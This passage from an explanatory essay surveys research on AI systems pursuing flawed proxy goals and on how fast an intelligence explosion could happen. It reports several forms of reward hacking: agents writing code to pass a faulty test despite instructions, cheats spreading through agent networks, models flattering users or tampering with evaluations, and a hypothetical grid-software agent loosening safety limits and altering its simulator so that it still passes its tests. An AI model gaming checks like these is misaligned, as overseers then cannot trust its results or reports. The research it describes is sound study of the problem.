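Their example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The site's true value is the sum of the four amounts, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement could bring all four to 5, for a total of 20, which is the best possible.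 This would raise the proxy from 4 to 10. The proxy could still rise to about 14 if diversity and well-being fell to zero, but the site's true value would then also be about 14, which is less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever things the proxy counts and however the robot raises its value. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one of the things the proxy leaves out must be able to fall far enough.

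In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the first condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Neth gives the example of a world whose value is its happiness plus its beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 units of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, its value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, although a better goal could have brought it to about 6.6. The first condition holds in this example but the second does not, and the floor on beauty limits the damage.

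The first condition also rules out any measure of value that has a worst possible score. Neth finds this implausible, since a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's simpler condition is that the proxy leaves out something that is not at its minimum today, and that any world where this thing reached its minimum would be worse than today's. If that holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. Drinking water and oxygen, which the companies in Critch's story use up, clearly meet this condition.

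All these results describe where the process ends but not how long it takes. Neth notes that estimating the speed would require further assumptions about how the system optimises. A more capable system should get further through the process in the same time, so in a fast takeoff the theorems' "long run" might last only months. But we can't determine from the theorems how far any actual system has got.

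Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found ways to avoid the loss. If the robot keeps everything that the proxy leaves out at its present level, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a long and partly unknown list of things, and designers use a proxy because they can't write the full list. Regularly updating the proxy also works in their model, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

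### Proxies that leave nothing out

A goal that includes everything that matters can still cause harm if it gives those things the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary AI system that runs a restaurant. The system cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for each. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it might buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

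Cross and colleagues also prove a more general result about outcomes in which nothing on the list can improve without something else getting worse. For any such outcome, there is a proxy that counts everything people value and still leads a powerful enough system to it. People may think poorly of some of these outcomes, such as the restaurant with many meals and miserable customers.

The paper also uses a railway example to show the effect of capability. An AI system controls two switches in front of two trains, which gives four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains crash, at 0. The system agrees with people about the first three but values the crash at 1. In one version of the model, a number k represents the system's power, and the probability of each outcome is proportional to e raised to k times the value the system gives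 it. When k is 0, all four settings are equally likely, so the chance of a crash is 25 per cent. With the system's values unchanged, that chance rises to about 70 per cent when k is 10 and over 99 per cent when k is 50.

Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with a continuum of states, such a proxy exists however closely developers require the system's values to match their own on a sample of outcomes. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike at the worst outcome to people's true values. They acknowledge that training wouldn't naturally produce this proxy, and they don't estimate how often it would arise. The theorem shows that passing a close comparison can't guarantee safety, but it isn't evidence that most systems that pass are dangerous.

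*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger claim. It gives conditions under which almost any fixed goal that rewards results, however the system achieves them, leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would do little damage, because it would lack the skill even to get its changes accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for having few outages might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. It could then loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that the software still passed its safety tests.

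The designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but the number of possible tricks makes this difficult. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information the designers would have to supply to make the goal safe. A safe goal has to identify a great many acceptable outcomes, because the designers don't know in advance which ones the system will be able to reach. Marklund and colleagues suggest that there might be millions or billions of these outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to describe.

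The basic theorem assumes that a system cannot infer anything about how much people like one outcome from how much they like another. An extended version assumes that the system can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People's preferences are more regular than that. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will almost certainly object to one in another, for the same reasons. How strongly the theorem applies to real systems therefore depends on how well they generalise from what they learn about people's preferences.

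The same model also gives a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law". Even a goal that contains little information about what people want can produce better results than people have now, if the system's capability is limited by the right amount. They add that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. Because the model predicts that a moderately capable system can produce good results even with a wrong goal, such results are weak evidence that the goal is safe to give to a more capable system.

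### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI system trained on people's judgements to score answers. The score is an imperfect proxy for an answer's true value. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the score, developers penalise it for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

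*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this penalty may fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result depends on the difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed quantities. Height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth is heavy-tailed, since one billionaire can raise a whole town's average.

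If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the answers' true value, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting model lets the true value rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can raise its average reward by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Suppose the reward model overrates one nonsensical answer by a million points. A language model that gives this answer once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 100 points on average. The penalty is small because the model has hardly changed, and its answers are no more useful.

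"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing, which is much milder than an ordinary catastrophe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a wider range of outcomes. Optimisation remains useful when the true goal has heavier tails than the error. As the error's tails grow heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models to see which case was more realistic. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores seemed mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. However, they thought the errors were probably related to the answers' true value, so the reassuring theorem doesn't strictly apply. They also warned that future sources of reward might have heavier tails.

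A different penalty can prevent some of the damage. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which can count rare but large departures from the starting model more heavily. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, this puts a finite limit on how much the reward can grow. In their experiments, it also kept the proxy and the true score closer together than the KL penalty did, even when they deliberately attacked the reward model. The failure that Kwa and colleagues found is therefore partly due to the KL penalty. A better penalty limits how far a system can exploit errors in the score, but it can't add what the score leaves out.

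### Where the true score peaks

The theorems don't show how soon optimisation begins to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold model's scores.

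They optimised for the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce answers that score higher. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed the formula

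R = d(a − bd)

where a is the initial benefit of optimising and b is how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1. At d = 2 the true reward is 1.6. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8, and at d = 10 it is zero, so all the optimisation has been wasted. Any more makes the answers worse than those of the starting model.

These values of a and b only illustrate the shape. The largest best-of-n experiment used the best of 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a d of about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 this way would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(a − b log d), so the penalty grows more slowly as d increases, but the true reward still peaks and then falls.

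The experiment separates several things that people might mean by "more capable". More optimisation against the same proxy eventually did harm. A larger proxy helped, because b became smaller and the gold score peaked at a higher level. A larger language model made little difference to the harm. A 6-billion-parameter model gave better answers from the start than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and it exploited the proxy by about the same amount.

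That is evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a wrong goal more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes. They also expected the models to be too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The gold model was itself a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment does not measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

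Later work has found similar limits with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. In its experiments, the less capable models relied more on simple cues such as answer length, the reverse of what we would expect if exploitation rose steadily with capability.

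*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and added the amount of training data to the formula. Performance grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data, whichever was smaller. Once the data is the limit, further optimisation brings no benefit. To double the amount of useful optimisation, developers have to square the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million. If optimisation grew quickly during a takeoff, people could hardly supply comparisons fast enough, and although AI systems could, their judgements would be another proxy.

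### Sudden changes of behaviour

A true score that declines smoothly gives people some warning, but the decline can also be abrupt, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, managing a diabetic patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies and made the agents larger by factors of roughly 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, true performance fell as the agents grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, because the larger agents had started behaving quite differently.

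In one of the traffic simulations, an agent controlled a car that had to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents joined the motorway and slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped on the slip road so that the more numerous cars already on the motorway could keep moving. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the cars on the slip road remained stopped. Testing only the smaller agents would not have revealed this problem.

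Some failures were less clear than others. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the general level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the proxy ignored the political damage from restricting people before they could see any danger, though a public health official might have called it a success.

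With the other four proxies, the larger agents did no worse. In one version of Riverraid, for example, the proxy rewarded an agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their true score also rose. A wrong goal becomes more harmful when greater ability gives a system a new way to raise its proxy score that damages the real goal, which happened in a little more than half of the cases in these experiments.

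### Cheating by current AI agents

Pan's agents learned each task from scratch and had no information about what their designers wanted. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, and the more capable ones are better at inferring what a user intends. If wrong goals caused harm only when a system misunderstood what people wanted, this should make more capable models safer.

However, language models often exploit their tests in subtler ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that they rarely fail at the whole task and instead learn to look good to whoever is evaluating them, for example by giving longer answers, flattering the user or tampering with the evaluation. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the evidence for this general kind of behaviour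 strong, citing more than 70 examples from various types of AI system. But she adds that whether a language model gamed a task or failed at it can be a matter of judgement.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) avoids most of this ambiguity by telling AI agents explicitly what not to do. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Vaid tested 20,111 agents across 17 experiments.

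| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

The note about acceptance was enough to make agents cheat without a team. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading it. When Vaid removed the note and left the record empty, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. A teammate's cheat also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why some copied a cheat even after the reviewer had rejected it.

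One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and from 17 to 58 per cent for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These differences don't follow a simple trend in capability. A better grasp of the designers' wishes can't explain them either, because every agent had instructions not to cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, but also cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

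Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheat in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents that cheated reached only 12 per cent. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

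The habit of cheating lasted longer within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect.

This suggests that a wrong goal can do more harm when more systems share their work, even if no single system becomes more capable. During a software intelligence explosion, thousands of agents in one company might read and build on one another's code, and the company might accept code based on automatic tests. A shortcut that passed one bad test could then spread before anyone looked at it. Vaid's results give little idea of how often this would start, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task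 was a programming problem with one faulty test.

### When failures have no steady direction

An AI system also has to be consistent to pursue a wrong goal effectively. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether the mistakes of AI models have a steady direction. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. If it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, its error is mostly bias. If its choices are scattered, the error is mostly variance. The total is given by

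error = bias² + variance

and the share that comes from variance is the model's incoherence. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal would appear as bias, whereas failures due to variance would look more like industrial accidents.

On hard tasks, the failures were often incoherent. In an artificial test environment, variance also came to account for nearly all the remaining error as models grew larger. This is good evidence that a capable model can fail without pursuing some other goal. A system that makes a different mistake each time would struggle to carry out a long plan to deceive a city about its crime rate.

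However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and it doesn't measure how reliable a system is. Suppose a larger model reduces its squared bias from 4 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3. Its incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but its total error halves and it becomes more consistent. Such a model would be better at carrying out a long plan, whatever the plan's goal.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. If a city judges its police system only by reported crime, a system that reliably lowers the count by suppressing reports has made no error by that measure. Measuring errors against the training objective can therefore reveal inner misalignment but not outer misalignment.

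### From a test to a whole economy

None of these experiments took place in conditions much like an economy run by AI, so how far their results apply to one depends on how it differs from the tests. Uuk and colleagues also found that none of the 19 studies they reviewed on loss of control gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use.

Some of the differences make a wrong goal more dangerous. A language model that exploits its reward model produces a bad answer and usually does no further damage. An AI system that runs factories can degrade water, air and land to well below what people need to survive. It may also be able to change the instruments that measure its performance, as happens in Christiano's story. Gao's models could not do either of these things. Neth adds that the same proxy does more harm when more places use it.

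Other differences make it less dangerous. The theorems assume a single system that can move every resource freely, and in most of them the goal never changes. In a real economy, other people own the farmland and the reservoirs, and they value things that the system's proxy leaves out. A company that tried to use up a town's drinking water would face opposition from the town's residents, the courts and other companies that needed the water. The limits on access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might also keep a system within the range where, according to Marklund and colleagues, even a poor goal does some good. These protections work only while people can enforce them, so they are strongest early in a takeoff.

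The experiments suggest that the harm depends on how hard a system optimises relative to the quality of its proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the proxy and the real goal, so the quality of the proxy matters more as capability grows. It proposes checking a system against requirements not used in its training. For example, a city could train its police system on reported crime and response times, then check the results with a survey of victims that was kept out of training. If the police were suppressing reports, the survey would probably reveal it. But if the city surveyed victims only once a year, an eight-month takeoff could begin and end between two surveys.

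## How fast could capabilities grow?

The eight-month takeoff in these examples is an assumption. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops that could accelerate AI progress: AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or help make more chips. Companies can install better software on the chips they already own, but new chips and the factories that make them take much longer to build. So if capabilities grow enormously within months, most of the growth will have to come from software.

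### The software loop

Researchers at an AI company improve its software by thinking of a change to a model's design, data or training, writing the code, running an experiment and studying the result. AI systems already do part of this work. Suppose they could do all of it as well as the researchers. A discovery that halved the computing power each system needs would let the company run twice as many of these systems on the same chips, and they might make the next discovery sooner.

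The next discovery may also be harder to make, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used a simple model to compare these two effects. If S is the level of software, measured by how much AI work a company can get out of a given set of chips, then

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

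where λ measures the return to research effort and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. When S doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But ideas are now harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

When λ = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes three months, the second takes 2.6 and the third 2.3. The total time stays below about 23 months however many doublings there are, so in the model S becomes infinite within two years. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.

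| Improvement in software | Time if λ = 1.2 | Time if λ = 1 | Time if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 17 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 22 months | 5 years | 25 years |

The three cases look similar for the first year, when people would be trying to work out which one they were in. Later, a modest difference in λ separates a fast takeoff from a slow one.

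A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, exclude this possibility from their version of the model because many researchers working in parallel are inefficient. But only the difference between λ and β affects the timetable, so λ = 0.9 and β = 0.7 would give the same 23 months.

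No real software could follow this curve to the end. The fortieth doubling would take about ten hours, too little time to train a large model, and the software would have to become a trillion times as efficient as it was at the start. Any task needs some minimum amount of computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, which can get at most twice as fast. AI may also improve some parts of the process much more than others. If training a model involves two necessary steps and AI speeds up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all the time. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

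Economists also developed the model for much slower growth. In a national economy, the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers might grow a thousandfold in two years. Nobody has observed how growth that fast affects λ or β.

### How big an explosion might be

If progress must eventually slow down, it matters how far it gets first. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They started from the moment when AI can do all AI research, then estimated how much this would speed up software progress at first, how quickly the returns to research would diminish, and how far software was from its limits.

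They thought the explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress. A year of progress here means what AI companies have recently achieved in a year through better software and more computing power combined, although in the explosion all the progress would come from better software.

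Davidson and Houlden relied heavily on guesswork, since nobody can yet measure any of their three quantities at the point that matters. Their central estimate is more moderate than the scenarios of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Three years of progress in one year would be a great acceleration, but it might not take AI from human level to far beyond it. Ten years of progress in one year plausibly would, and Davidson and Houlden considered that pace unlikely but far from negligible.

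### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and the rest on the final training of its models. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

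Davidson examined this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Under one common assumption, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold if computing power stayed the same. Giving researchers and computing power equal weight roughly reproduces this figure. If a company has L times as many researchers as now, its pace is multiplied by

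(½ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with ρ = −0.2. Ten times as many researchers would speed up progress 2.8 times, a thousand times as many would speed it up 10 times, and a million times as many 24 times. The multiple never exceeds 32.

That limit depends greatly on ρ, which describes how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. The limit falls to about 6 if ρ is −0.4 and rises to about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, people in this debate generally agree that ρ is negative but disagree about its size.

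Takeoff could still be fast even if there is a limit on the speed of progress. A company working at ten times the present pace would make nearly seven years of software progress in eight months, as long as ideas did not become much harder to find. The bottleneck is a stronger argument against the simple model's infinite growth than against a dangerous amount of growth.

Whitfill and Wu examined what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58. A value above 1 means that the two can readily replace each other, and below 1 that each is of limited use without the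 other. The estimate suggests that enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully.

However, the companies' models were also growing, so an experiment near the size of the best models needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these large experiments a company could run, instead of its total computing power, their estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, in which case even a fixed team of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

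The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data are also poor, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing power was always a third of what it used for training. Any other fixed ratio would give the same elasticities, but if the ratio changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both of them co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

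A shortage of chips could also slow progress by limiting the gains from better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that such methods had multiplied efficiency by about 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 a year for the largest. If many improvements help only larger models, a company that can't enlarge its training runs will gradually stop benefiting from new ideas. But companies may have found methods that suit large models because they kept building larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without extra computing power, though nobody knows how many they would find.

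### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how useful AI must be in research before progress can accelerate without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. On past trends, a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. For AI-driven progress to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research output by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per full point.

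Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The company would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive. No one has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have required about a ninefold gain over the same period.

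Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true figure may be below 9 per cent. But an average can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to allow that unless the models were becoming more useful. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

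Two months later METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent a further increase.

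Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. And a doubled pace of research doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI might double the pace once and then help no further. Mowshowitz points out that a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that each gain in capability will help research at least as much as the last.

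### Direct measurements of progress

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely in software. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued at that rate, in a little under two years models would be completing tasks that take a person a full working year.

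This growth is rapid, but it isn't by itself evidence of the runaway case in Eth and Davidson's model, where each doubling takes less time than the last. METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling time has since shortened slightly, but METR also changed the tasks, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration.

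A time horizon measured on checkable tasks may also overstate how close AI is to doing all of AI research. Training by trial and error works less well for decisions that a computer can't grade, such as which research direction to pursue. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI capability, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

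*Research Acceleration: The Jagged Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the real research tasks they are given. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

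The overall rate can double only once more, to 92 per cent, so it can't keep growing at this pace for long. More importantly, these are short tasks that staff chose to hand over. The rate will understate progress if staff hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and it will overstate how much of the research AI can do if they hand over only tasks that suit an agent.

The tasks left to people also matter more than their number suggests. If AI did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go less than twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that make AI cheaper to run from those that let it take over tasks only people could do. In its model, cheaper AI brings less and less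 benefit while people still have to do some essential part of the work. Research might therefore speed up moderately for years, then very suddenly as AI took over the last few tasks. The model leaves out computing power, however, which could become the new limit and prevent the sudden increase.

One of the last research tasks to be automated might be choosing which experiments to run, an ability researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems. A model or human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 recruited experts on each problem. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

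An AI researcher that learns as much from one experiment as a person learns from 2.3 in effect more than doubles a company's computing power for experiments. This is evidence for Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, in which good researchers can make up for scarce chips. But the result comes from only eight problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn chose. A research company must also decide which problems deserve its chips, and the tests that METR's staff rejected were closer to that kind of decision.

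Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that include every stage of development run as high as 10-fold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount.

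If better algorithms have produced most of the gains in capability, a company could make great progress without larger training runs, as a software intelligence explosion requires. But Anthropic made these discoveries while its supply of chips for experiments was growing, so they don't show what it could have discovered with a fixed supply. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

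That supply is growing more slowly than it was. Epoch AI's *New Global AI Computing Capacity Is Doubling Every 9 Months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues used an earlier estimate, which put the doubling time at seven months. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. But at 2.5-fold a year, the computing power sold each quarter would not quite double during an eight-month takeoff. If experiments are the bottleneck, the supply of chips would keep progress much closer to its present pace.

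### Laboratories, factories and institutions

These measurements all concern AI research or similar work, and other activities may speed up much less. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms, which are enough for the software loop, from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. They think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while less orderly fields lag behind.

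*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the bolder forecast that a century of technological progress will take less than ten years once AI can do roughly as much intellectual work as humanity. AI's capacity for such work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. The paper, too, expects uneven progress, with the fastest advances in mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work largely by reasoning or simulation, and slower ones in drug development and particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

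Building things also takes time, and people can block it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Such opposition could slow the whole loop if AI progress depends on more chips, but existing data centres might be enough if it depends mainly on software.

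Institutions may change least, because people can't think or negotiate ten times faster and many procedures have fixed timetables. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The agency's rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century in which events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

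A laboratory could therefore have a system far beyond human ability while factories, armies and laws were still much like today's. Slow construction would hold back a system that needed its own mines and robots, as the automated companies do in Critch's flash economy, but would be less of an obstacle to one that could achieve its goal through computers and the people who use them.

### When it might happen

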